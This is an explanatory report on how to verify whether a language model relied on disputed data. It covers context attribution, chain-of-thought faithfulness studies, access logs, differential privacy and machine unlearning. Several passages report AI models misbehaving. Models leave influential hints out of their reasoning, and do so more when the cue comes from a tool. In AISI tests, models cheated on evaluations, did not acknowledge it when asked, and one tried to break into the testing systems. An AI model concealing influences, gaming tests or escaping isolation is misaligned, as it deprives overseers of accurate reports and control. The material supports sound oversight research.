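The scores predict the effects of removal well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports ContextCite's linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation also used for training data attribution. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across three open models and three datasets, and was lowest for every model on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents and selected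 the cases where these changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of them.

The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer, though the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs work for every sentence of the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method called AT2 that reduces this computation. It uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. AT2 learns from about 64,000 runs which of these weights predict the effects of removal. It can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single pass through the model, about as accurately as methods that repeat the removals for every answer.

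None of these scores comes with a guarantee, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for a method that estimates the effect of removing each token. The number of model evaluations required depends on the permitted error, not the length of the prompt. The proof requires a stability condition like the one in Gunn's method for training data, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

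Duplicates cause the same problem here as in training data, because a linear formula cannot represent the effect of removing all the copies at once. ContextCite can also miss indirect use. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can calculate the age from the first. A tester can avoid this by removing the document and generating the whole answer again.

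### When the content is already in the weights

A source can get a low attribution score because it is irrelevant or because the model learned the same content in training. Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on models before and after fine-tuning them on cybersecurity documents, and included passages from those documents in the models' context. The passage rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed by only 0.34–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top-ranked passages. They then used the scores to try to identify which passages contained material from the fine-tuning data. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

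In the planner's case, suppose the chatbot's software had also retrieved the original chats while the new model was answering. The model produced the rule in 300 of 1,000 attempts without them, so removing the chats might have made little difference. The developer could accurately report a low score for the retrieved chats, even though the model had learned the rule from exercises based on those same chats.

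### Citations added after the fact

Many chatbots list sources for their answers, but a source can support a statement without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In its example, a model answers a question about the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree, so the citation is correct but not faithful. Some systems work this way by design, with a second language model looking for supporting documents after the first has finished writing.

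A document's absence from a list of citations is also poor evidence that the model did not use it. If a model misreads a document and makes a false statement as a result, a search for sources that support the statement may find nothing, even though removing the document would reveal its influence.

Tools that match text by similarity have the same weakness. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a service that monitors an agent's inputs and outputs and finds the most similar input passage for each output sentence. The service doesn't need access to the model's internals, and it may be useful for finding candidate passages. But the most similar passage may not be the one that changed the answer, so the tester still has to remove it and rerun the model.

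### What the model's stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A verifier could read it, or ask the model afterwards what it used. Researchers test how complete such accounts are by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a cue, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

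Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

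| Model | Influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% | Young |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | Young |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | Young |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% | Young |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second way of judging Young's results raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some switches may have had causes other than the hint.

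The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A claimant who sees only the answer would therefore learn little about what influenced it.

In a dispute over data, the material is more likely to have come from a file or a search than from the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference on 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared with the same wording in either the user's message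 or a tool result. Among answers that matched the preference, they measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all answers given with a cue that matched the preference even though the reasoning did not state the decision. This share was higher with tool cues for every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, so the rates do not measure concealed influence exactly. But comparing the two positions is still informative because the wording of the cue was identical.

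Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking a simulated computer system. Every model sometimes tried something outside the rules, such as searching the internet for a solution. When asked later, the models did not consistently acknowledge these attempts, and they often had not discussed them in their reasoning either.

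If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a document, that is some evidence that the model didn't use it, and the strength of this evidence can be calculated in the same way as for a negative membership test. Suppose the chance that a model used a document starts at 50%, and its reasoning never mentions documents it did not use. If the reasoning mentions influential documents 25% of the time, the absence of a mention lowers the probability of use to 43%. If it mentions them 89.9% of the time, the highest rate that Young measured, the probability falls to 9%. A verifier would rarely know which rate applies, since a disputed document may be much less conspicuous than a planted hint.

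### Benchmark answers found by searching

A model can give a correct benchmark answer that it never saw in training if it finds the answer online during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination. At the mildest level, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the next level, the agent finds material about the question itself, which narrows the search. At the most serious level, the agent finds a page with the answer and only has to copy it.

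Unlike contamination through training, these searches leave a record that evaluators can examine. AISI reviews its test transcripts by hand and uses a language model to flag suspicious actions. Because that model can miss cases, AISI treats the automated counts as lower bounds. To measure how much a score depended on leaked answers, an evaluator could repeat the test with the benchmark's pages blocked. Turning off web search altogether would be a poor comparison, because the tested model would also lose the legitimate sources it is meant to find.

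### What logs and isolation establish

A complete access log can show that a file was never opened, which none of the statistical tests can do. It can therefore prove claims like OpenAI's that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. For that, the log must also be impossible to alter and cover every tool and every person who wrote a prompt.

It is hard to record everything an agent reads because it may have several ways to reach the same data. If it can run programs, it might open a file without using the tool that records file access. It might also read a copy under another name, a summary in its memory, or a message from a second agent that had opened the original. Recording access in the storage system would catch more of these reads than recording only the agent's tool calls, but someone would still have to identify the copies and summaries.

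A verifier could check the log for gaps by opening files at unannounced times and looking for the corresponding entries. If the log recorded all of 300 such accesses, the verifier could be 95% confident that the log missed fewer than about 1% of accesses of that kind. The result would not cover ways of accessing the files that the verifier had not tried.

Protecting the log from alteration matters because the developer usually keeps it and may benefit from deleting an entry. An outside party could receive each entry as the system creates it. This would prevent later changes but would not reveal an access that the system failed to record.

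People who write prompts can also bring information into a session. An employee who read the planner's chats in March could describe the central idea in a prompt in October, and the October log would show no access to the chats. The verifier therefore needs the full text of every prompt, including instructions hidden from the user, and a record of which prompt writers had already opened the data. No log can rule out that a prompt writer heard about the idea from a colleague.

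A log entry showing that an agent opened a file is weaker evidence of what the model used than a reliable record that nobody opened it, because the software around a model may shorten or discard material before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) found that one such system discarded a third of all tool results while 93% of the space for the model's input was empty. A log can establish what the model received only if it contains the exact input for every call to the model.

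A verifier with those inputs and the original weights could also look for omissions by calculating how likely the model is to produce the recorded output from the recorded input. If the developer had left out a document that strongly shaped the answer, that likelihood would probably be surprisingly low. This check could miss a document that had only a small effect.

Isolating the model reduces the number of routes the log has to cover. If the developer runs the model on a computer with no network connection, the model can't search the web or open remote files, and the verifier can inspect everything stored on the computer. But the isolation has to hold even if the model tries to get around it. In one AISI test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed but set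 off a security alert.

Neither logs nor isolation can show what was already in the weights. The new model in the planner's case could produce the delivery rule on a disconnected computer with no files, because training on the forty practice problems had already changed its weights. If the prompt contained no help, the verifier would know that the model had either learned the rule in training or worked it out afresh. To tell which, the verifier would still need evidence about the training data and its effect.

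## Training that limits influence from the start

A developer can also train in a way that limits how much any one item can affect the model, or that keeps certain data out of it. The verifier must then check whether the developer followed the method it described and whether that method covers the disputed data, rather than work out from the finished model what it learned from that data.

### Differential privacy

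Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any single record. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record x. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr(model in S, after training on D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, after training on D′) + δ

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε keeps the two probabilities close together, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. The limit carries over to the model's outputs, provided the prompt does not itself come from x. It therefore applies directly to the two probabilities that define counterfactual dependence.

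The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of examples at random, giving every example in the dataset the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example, which describes how it would push the weights. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to C. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total. For each weight, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
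4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping stops any example from adding more than C to the total in one step, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to distinguish from chance. An accounting program adds up the possible leakage over all steps to compute ε for a chosen δ.

With ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e², or about 7.4. An output that would occur 0.1% of the time without x can occur at most 0.74% of the time with it. The limit allows much larger changes, in percentage points, for common outputs. An output that would occur half the time without x could occur up to 93% of the time with it, because the probability that it doesn't occur can fall from 50% to 6.8%. So ε = 2 stops one record from turning a rare output into a common one, but it does not make the no-dependence claim literally true.

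The same inequality limits membership tests. At a 1% false positive rate, no test for a single record can have more than about 7.4% power, so a claimant will have trouble proving that the developer used their record, even if it did.

For several records, the multipliers compound. In the planner's case, the model would produce the delivery rule 0.1% of the time without the practice problems. One record could raise this to at most 0.74%, two to 5.5% and three to 40%. The model actually produced the rule 30% of the time. The guarantee would have ruled out that rate if the rule had appeared in one or two records, but not if it had appeared in three, let alone forty.

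### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy when it came out in September 2025, and it still seems to be. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2, and achieved ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

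Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches were this large to reduce the effect of the noise, since the software adds the same amount of noise however many gradients it sums. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed amount of computation for this kind of training. The best choice is usually a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use.

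The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Model | Differential privacy | School science (ARC-E) | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 52% | 39% | 11% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 71% | 61% | 40% |
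| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | No | 51% | 48% | 6% |

The gap is widest on trivia, perhaps because the method hides facts that appear in only a few documents, and many facts do. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap when the models wrote freely about AI. VaultGemma averaged 43% for factual accuracy, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. A developer of a leading commercial model would be unlikely to accept losses like these across all of pretraining.

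### Why a repeated idea gets through

In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in a single training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to state it. This is because of the noise added in training, which for VaultGemma had a standard deviation of about 0.61C in any one direction. A single sequence can push by at most C, which is hard to distinguish from the noise, but a thousand sequences in a batch that teach the same thing can push by up to 1,000C in the same direction. The model also needs this effect to learn grammar.

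A long text also counts as many records. Google's software split long documents into sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A novel fills more than a hundred sequences even if it appears only once, so the guarantee doesn't help determine whether VaultGemma relied on a particular novel.

Repetition probably also explains why two results on memorisation conflict. Google prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages and found none that it had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given the first half of one long, random-looking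 code, VaultGemma supplied the second half. Diwan and colleagues could not check Google's training data. Their result is compatible with the guarantee because the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

Where data belongs to identifiable users, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as a single record. For the planner, that record would have to include every chat and all forty practice problems, so the developer's software would need to track whose chats each problem came from. Even then, other people's records could contain the same information. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice telling Bob something private, which Bob repeats to someone else. Bob's messages would still contain that information after Alice's were removed.

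A developer could avoid most of the drawbacks of differential privacy by using it only in the stage that trains on customers' conversations. The VaultGemma report warns that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, but that does not matter in a dispute about chats used only in the later stage.

An outsider still has to trust that the developer clipped the gradients, added the noise and divided the data into records as stated. Google has published code for the main steps, and Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes it. Experts can check that code for mistakes, but it does not prove which settings Google used in a particular run. Tests with planted canaries could disprove a claimed ε if they detected single records more often than that ε allows. Passing such a test would only weakly support the claim, because ordinary models also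 rarely reveal a text that appeared once.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness limits the probability of each output instead of limiting the whole model. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed it for copyright, where a claimant must show both that the defendant had access to a work and that the result is substantially similar to it. For each protected work c, the definition uses a "safe" model that never had access to c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt q, work c and output y,

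p(y, given q) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_c(y, given q)

With k = 3, for example, any output is at most eight times as likely as it would be from the safe model.

In their basic construction, which adds no noise, the developer splits the training data into two halves and trains one model on each. A work that occurs only once is in one half, so the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. For each prompt, the combined model gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. No output can then be more than 1/Z times as likely as under either model, which gives k = log₂(1/Z). If the two models largely agree, Z is close to 1 and the limit is tight. If one model has memorised a passage to which the other gives a very low probability, the passage normally stays improbable in the combined model.

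Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that such models can still copy word for word. One proof relies on repeated use, since the limit applies to each prompt separately. Cohen constructs models that satisfy the limit for any k above zero but let a user rebuild the whole training set from many small leaks.

The other proof exploits the division by Z. It uses a training program that also stores every work in a lookup table under a plain description of its ideas. When a user enters the description of a work in the first half, the first model gives that work a probability of 100%, and the second model gives it a tiny probability. No other output has a probability above zero under both models, so dividing by Z raises the work's probability to 100%. The theorem still holds, but k is so large for this prompt that the limit is useless. Nobody would build a product this way by accident,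 and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may help in many natural settings. A developer who relies on it would still have to report k for the disputed prompt and count every query the user made.

Duplicates are also a problem, because if a work appears in both halves, neither model is safe. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) objects on legal grounds that such definitions restrict too much, since copyright does not protect facts and ideas and permits some uses of protected wording. They also restrict too little when protected wording appears in many documents.

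Later methods use a separate safe model trained only on openly licensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) paired a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B. At each token, the method mixes the two models' predictions, and it gives the safe model more weight whenever the mixture would otherwise differ from the safe model's predictions by more than a set budget. On passages from 16 copyrighted novels and several pairs of models, this removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the larger model and the safe one. With Llama, it took only about 1.1 times the usual computation.

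Such a budget protects wording much better than ideas. Suppose a strict version of the limit allows a factor of e^0.1 per token, or e^50 over 500 tokens. A page of a novel might have a probability of e^−1,500 under the safe model, so the model would still have practically no chance of producing it. But the planner's rule had a probability of 0.1%, or about e^−7, so the budget would allow the model to produce it every time.

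*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) examines a limit that does not grow with the length of the output. The safe model writes n drafts, and any other system, even one trained on the disputed work, picks one. This makes any output at most n times as likely as it was in a single draft. With 64 drafts, the planner's rule could appear at most about 6% of the time. But every answer has to come from the safe model, which usually writes less well.

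### The clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, including repeated prompts. It borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it must do, without seeing the original. The definition considers hypothetical models trained after the developer removed a work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, with any such model, the user would produce something substantially similar to an excluded work with probability at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if β-blameless users copy a protected work with probability at most κ when they use the real model.

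Cohen proves that differential privacy meets this definition if no more than one item in the training data derives from any one protected work. The risk is then at most

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of protected works that the data draws on. With VaultGemma's ε and δ and 10,000 works, a user who wanted to keep the risk below 1% would need a β of about 1 in 7 million. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, but nobody can measure it, not even the user.

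The condition on the data is just as demanding. Cohen thinks experts could prepare tens of thousands of items this way, at considerable expense, but calls it hopeless for pretraining. Experts with access to the data could at least check whether a work appears in it too often, and Cohen suggests making the developer pay for copying when it does. The definition would not help the planner, whose complaint is about a method, because copyright does not protect methods.

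### Permitted data and date limits

A simpler approach is to exclude whole categories of data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, collected to show that such text is enough to train a capable model. Because the dataset is public, anyone can search it for a disputed work. Even if the search doesn't find the work, the dataset may contain text derived from it, such as an openly licensed review that quotes a protected novel at length.

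The main drawback is a narrower range of training text. *SILO Language Models* (2023) lists 27.1 billion tokens of public-domain legal text in its training data, but only 0.2 billion of news. It makes up for such gaps by keeping riskier text in a separate store that the model retrieves from while answering. The operator can delete a document from the store without retraining the model.

Other developers exclude everything written after a certain date. Finance researchers want such models because a model that has read about a market crash cannot be fairly tested on predicting it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) and *DatedGPT* (2026) both describe families of chat models with successive cutoff dates. Historians have models with much earlier cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces one for Polish and lists several others, including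 a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1913.

Keeping later text out of training data is difficult. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They used a filter to remove anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also used two present-day Claude models in post-training, one to judge talkie's answers and one to hold practice conversations with it. After this stage, an earlier version wrote in lists like a modern chatbot. Talkie also performs worse on standard tests than a twin trained on modern web pages, and leaving out questions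 that someone in 1930 could not have answered only halves the gap.

Asking a model about events after its training cutoff can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events, in which history models generally kept to their cutoffs. But a model that often fails to recall events from before its cutoff might also fail to recall leaked information from after it.

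An outsider does not need to trust the developer's account of the data if the developer published the model's weights before the data existed. For example, weights published in March cannot depend on chats that took place in April, and anyone who downloaded the weights in March can confirm this. A stated training cutoff is much weaker evidence because it may be wrong.

### Data in a removable module

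Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model in which each data owner's contribution sits in a separate module. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks, or experts. Training works as follows:

1. The developer trains a public model on public data, in this case 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.
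2. Each owner copies part of that model as a new expert and trains only the copy, plus a short list of numbers for the router, on the owner's own data. Everything else stays fixed.
3. The developer combines the experts into one model without training them together.

If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes the owner's expert and its router entry. No other part of the model has learned from that data, so what remains is the model that the developer would have built without it. (A related method, which splits the training data so that deleting an item requires retraining only one part, belongs with unlearning.)

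This makes counterfactual dependence unusually easy to measure. A tester can ask the same question 1,000 times with the module on and 1,000 times with it off and compare the results. For an ordinary model, the same comparison would require retraining.

With seven such modules, the average score across 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. In a smaller trial with three modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much training computation, and 46.3 with an equal amount. Separation therefore lowers quality somewhat, though far less than differential privacy did for VaultGemma. The combined model is also larger and slower. One version with three experts needed 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary model to produce an answer.

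The guarantee covers an owner's whole dataset, so removing one document means retraining that owner's expert. The guarantee is weaker if the developer and owners use an optional last step to improve the router, in which owners pick out public documents that resemble their private data and the developer adjusts all the router entries on everyone's selections. Deleting an owner's module afterwards does not undo those adjustments. The average score without this step was 51.3, so skipping it to keep the guarantee strict sacrifices little performance. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that taking part also reveals roughly what an owner's data is about, because a FlexOlmo router entry starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.

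An outsider with the weights can check part of the developer's account by comparing the shared layers with the published public model. They should match exactly, and any difference would show that someone had changed them. The outsider must still trust that the public model and the other owners' modules learned nothing from the disputed data or from copies or summaries of it. If the developer had put the planner's chats in a module but the forty practice problems in the public data, switching off the module would not remove the rule.

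Customers of a hosted chatbot can verify even less, since they cannot see which modules are running, whether a safe model is limiting the answers, or whether the weights came from the training run the developer described. To check where the weights came from, they would need records of the run that the developer could not have altered afterwards, or a cryptographic proof that the run followed the stated procedure.

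## Unlearning and how it is checked

Few developers build such limits into a large model, so by the time someone asks for their data to be removed, the model has usually already learned from it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never trained it on certain data. A developer who succeeds could say that the model no longer relies on the data.

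### Who demands deletion

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA let people demand that a company delete their personal data, and US courts can order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright. But deleting a record from a company's disks does not change a model already trained on it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. The first such order, in 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data about Facebook users. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes the order as covering algorithms and other work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. Locke Lord (2024), a law firm, lists similar actions between 2021 and 2023 against Everalbum, Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo. Everalbum ran a photo app that allegedly kept the pictures of people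 who had closed their accounts. The FTC required it to delete those pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos.

In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and told the office of a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the models may survive elsewhere, through licensing or in other models derived from them.

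Deleting a whole model also throws away everything it learned from other data. Unlearning is an attempt to remove only the effect of the disputed data.

### What "as if never trained on it" means

Let A be the training method, D the training data and U the part to delete. The unlearning method M takes the trained model A(D) and returns a new one. Exact unlearning requires that

distribution of M(A(D), D, U) = distribution of A(D without U)

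Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. Strict versions use the (ε, δ) inequality from differential privacy, while looser ones require only that the new model score like a retrained one on certain tests. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out that an auditor generally can't check whether a model meets these definitions, because they refer to a retrained model that nobody has.

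Neither definition requires the model to forget the content of U, because other training texts may contain the same information. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the influence of particular data "untraining", and use "unlearning" only for removing a whole concept or skill. In their terms, a non-reliance claim is about untraining.

The result also depends on what U contains. In the planner's case, U would have to include the forty practice problems, because exact unlearning of the original chats would change nothing.

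### Sharded training

Retraining from scratch without U is exact unlearning, but it is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the cost in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the data into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
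3. Divide each shard into slices and add them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for example by a vote.

Suppose a developer splits a million records into 20 shards, each with 10 slices, and makes the same number of passes through the data at every stage. Stage 1 covers one slice, stage 2 covers two, and so on, so a shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work. If someone wants a record in slice 7 deleted, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that slice and repeats stages 7 to 10 without the record, which takes 34 units. The average over all ten slices is 38.5 units, or 70% of the work for one shard. One deletion therefore costs about 3.5% of the work of training all 20 shards. (Like Bourtoule and colleagues, this assumes that training time grows in proportion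 to the amount of data.)

The saving shrinks quickly when requests affect several shards, a limitation that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also describes. If the planner's forty practice problems were scattered at random, they would fall in about 17 of the 20 shards. The developer could avoid this by keeping everything derived from one user in one shard, provided it tracks derived data.

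Sharding can also lower quality, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), simple tasks lose no accuracy, but complex ones need techniques such as transfer learning, in which each model starts from a model that already has general skills. The deletion guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model. A chatbot built this way would also have to run 20 models for every answer.

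### Approximate methods for language models

Developers of large language models mostly consider cheaper methods, which adjust the finished model or the software around it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, separates methods that change the weights from methods that intervene while the model is running. The main approaches are:

- *Gradient ascent*: train in reverse, changing the weights to raise the loss on the text to forget. Because this can ruin the model, gradient difference adds ordinary training on other text. It minimises −L(forget) + α × L(retain), where a larger α gives more protection to the rest of the model's knowledge.
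- *Replacement answers*: train the model to give wrong answers about the topic or to say that it doesn't know. Related methods, including DPO and NPO, train it to avoid its original answers.
- *Misdirection*: change the weights so that prompts on the topic produce disturbed activations (the numbers passed between layers), while activations for other prompts stay the same. The best-known version is RMU.
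- *Subtraction*: record how each item changed the weights during training, and subtract those changes later. This method, amnesiac unlearning, leaves an indirect effect, because later training steps started from weights that the item had already changed.
- *Filters*: leave the weights alone and alter the prompt, the reasoning or the activations during use. *K-Bench* warns that this may suppress an output while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

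### What the usual checks miss

The obvious check is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without U. Researchers do this with small models, but a developer able to retrain the disputed model would have little need for an approximate method.

Membership tests need no retraining, but if a test is too weak to detect the text before unlearning, its failure to detect the text afterwards is not evidence of forgetting. Damage to the model can also look like forgetting on these tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports that, on a model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning with DPO or NPO multiplied the perplexity of the targeted text by about 10³¹. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, so a membership test would indicate that the text was never in the training data. But a model that had never trained on the text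 would have far lower perplexity on it.

A dishonest developer can also fool checks that look only at outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed two ways to do this with image classifiers. To fake deleting a whole category, they adjusted only the model's last layer. To fake deleting individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a program that recognised those pictures and responded to them with the model's answers for pictures outside its training data. Both tricks succeeded about 97% of the time.

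Zhou and colleagues then compared the activations of the original and final models, using retained pictures as a control. This check rejected more than 99% of the deceptions and correctly judged about 95–99% of submissions overall. But it requires access to both models' internals, and the developer must not be able to fake the activations.

Planted markers can provide stronger evidence. In one version, the data owner adds a small pattern of pixels to some pictures and gives them a wrong label, so that a model trained on them gives that label whenever the pattern appears. The owner later asks the developer to delete these pictures and tests whether the pattern still triggers the wrong label. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that such checks usually require changing the data before training, and that most cover only a small set of samples chosen in advance. As with canaries,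 a developer who recognised the markers could remove only those.

Benchmarks test unlearning methods rather than a developer's claim about a particular model. With TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on biographies of invented people, which it could not have learned about anywhere else. They then try to make it forget some of the biographies and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the others. MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, whether it reveals that the text was in its training data, and how well it does on other tasks.

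An unlearning method that scores well on these benchmarks may not work as well on pretraining data, because the model has usually learned the test material in a short fine-tuning stage. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods hardly changed the internal workings of models tested on TOFU or on MUSE's news articles. This could mean that little change was needed or that the methods had failed, and the internal measurements don't show which.

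### Knowledge that comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) count a fact as removed if the model's weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, had the fact been different. For example, a model that has fully unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should have the same weights it would have had if the founding year were 1949 and the training data had contained that date.

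To test for hidden knowledge, they divided the facts to be unlearned into groups, such as the dates of unrelated events, so that knowing one group wouldn't help in guessing another. After unlearning, they trained the model on some groups and questioned it about another. If the model had lost the facts in that group, training on the others could not have restored them. They tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and considered only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their original accuracy on other tasks.

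For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same further training. The questions were multiple choice, so some of that accuracy came from guessing, but most of the knowledge was still there. If the original model scored 60% and guessing would give 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts taught in fine-tuning are harder to recover, in which case TOFU would make unlearning look more durable than it is.

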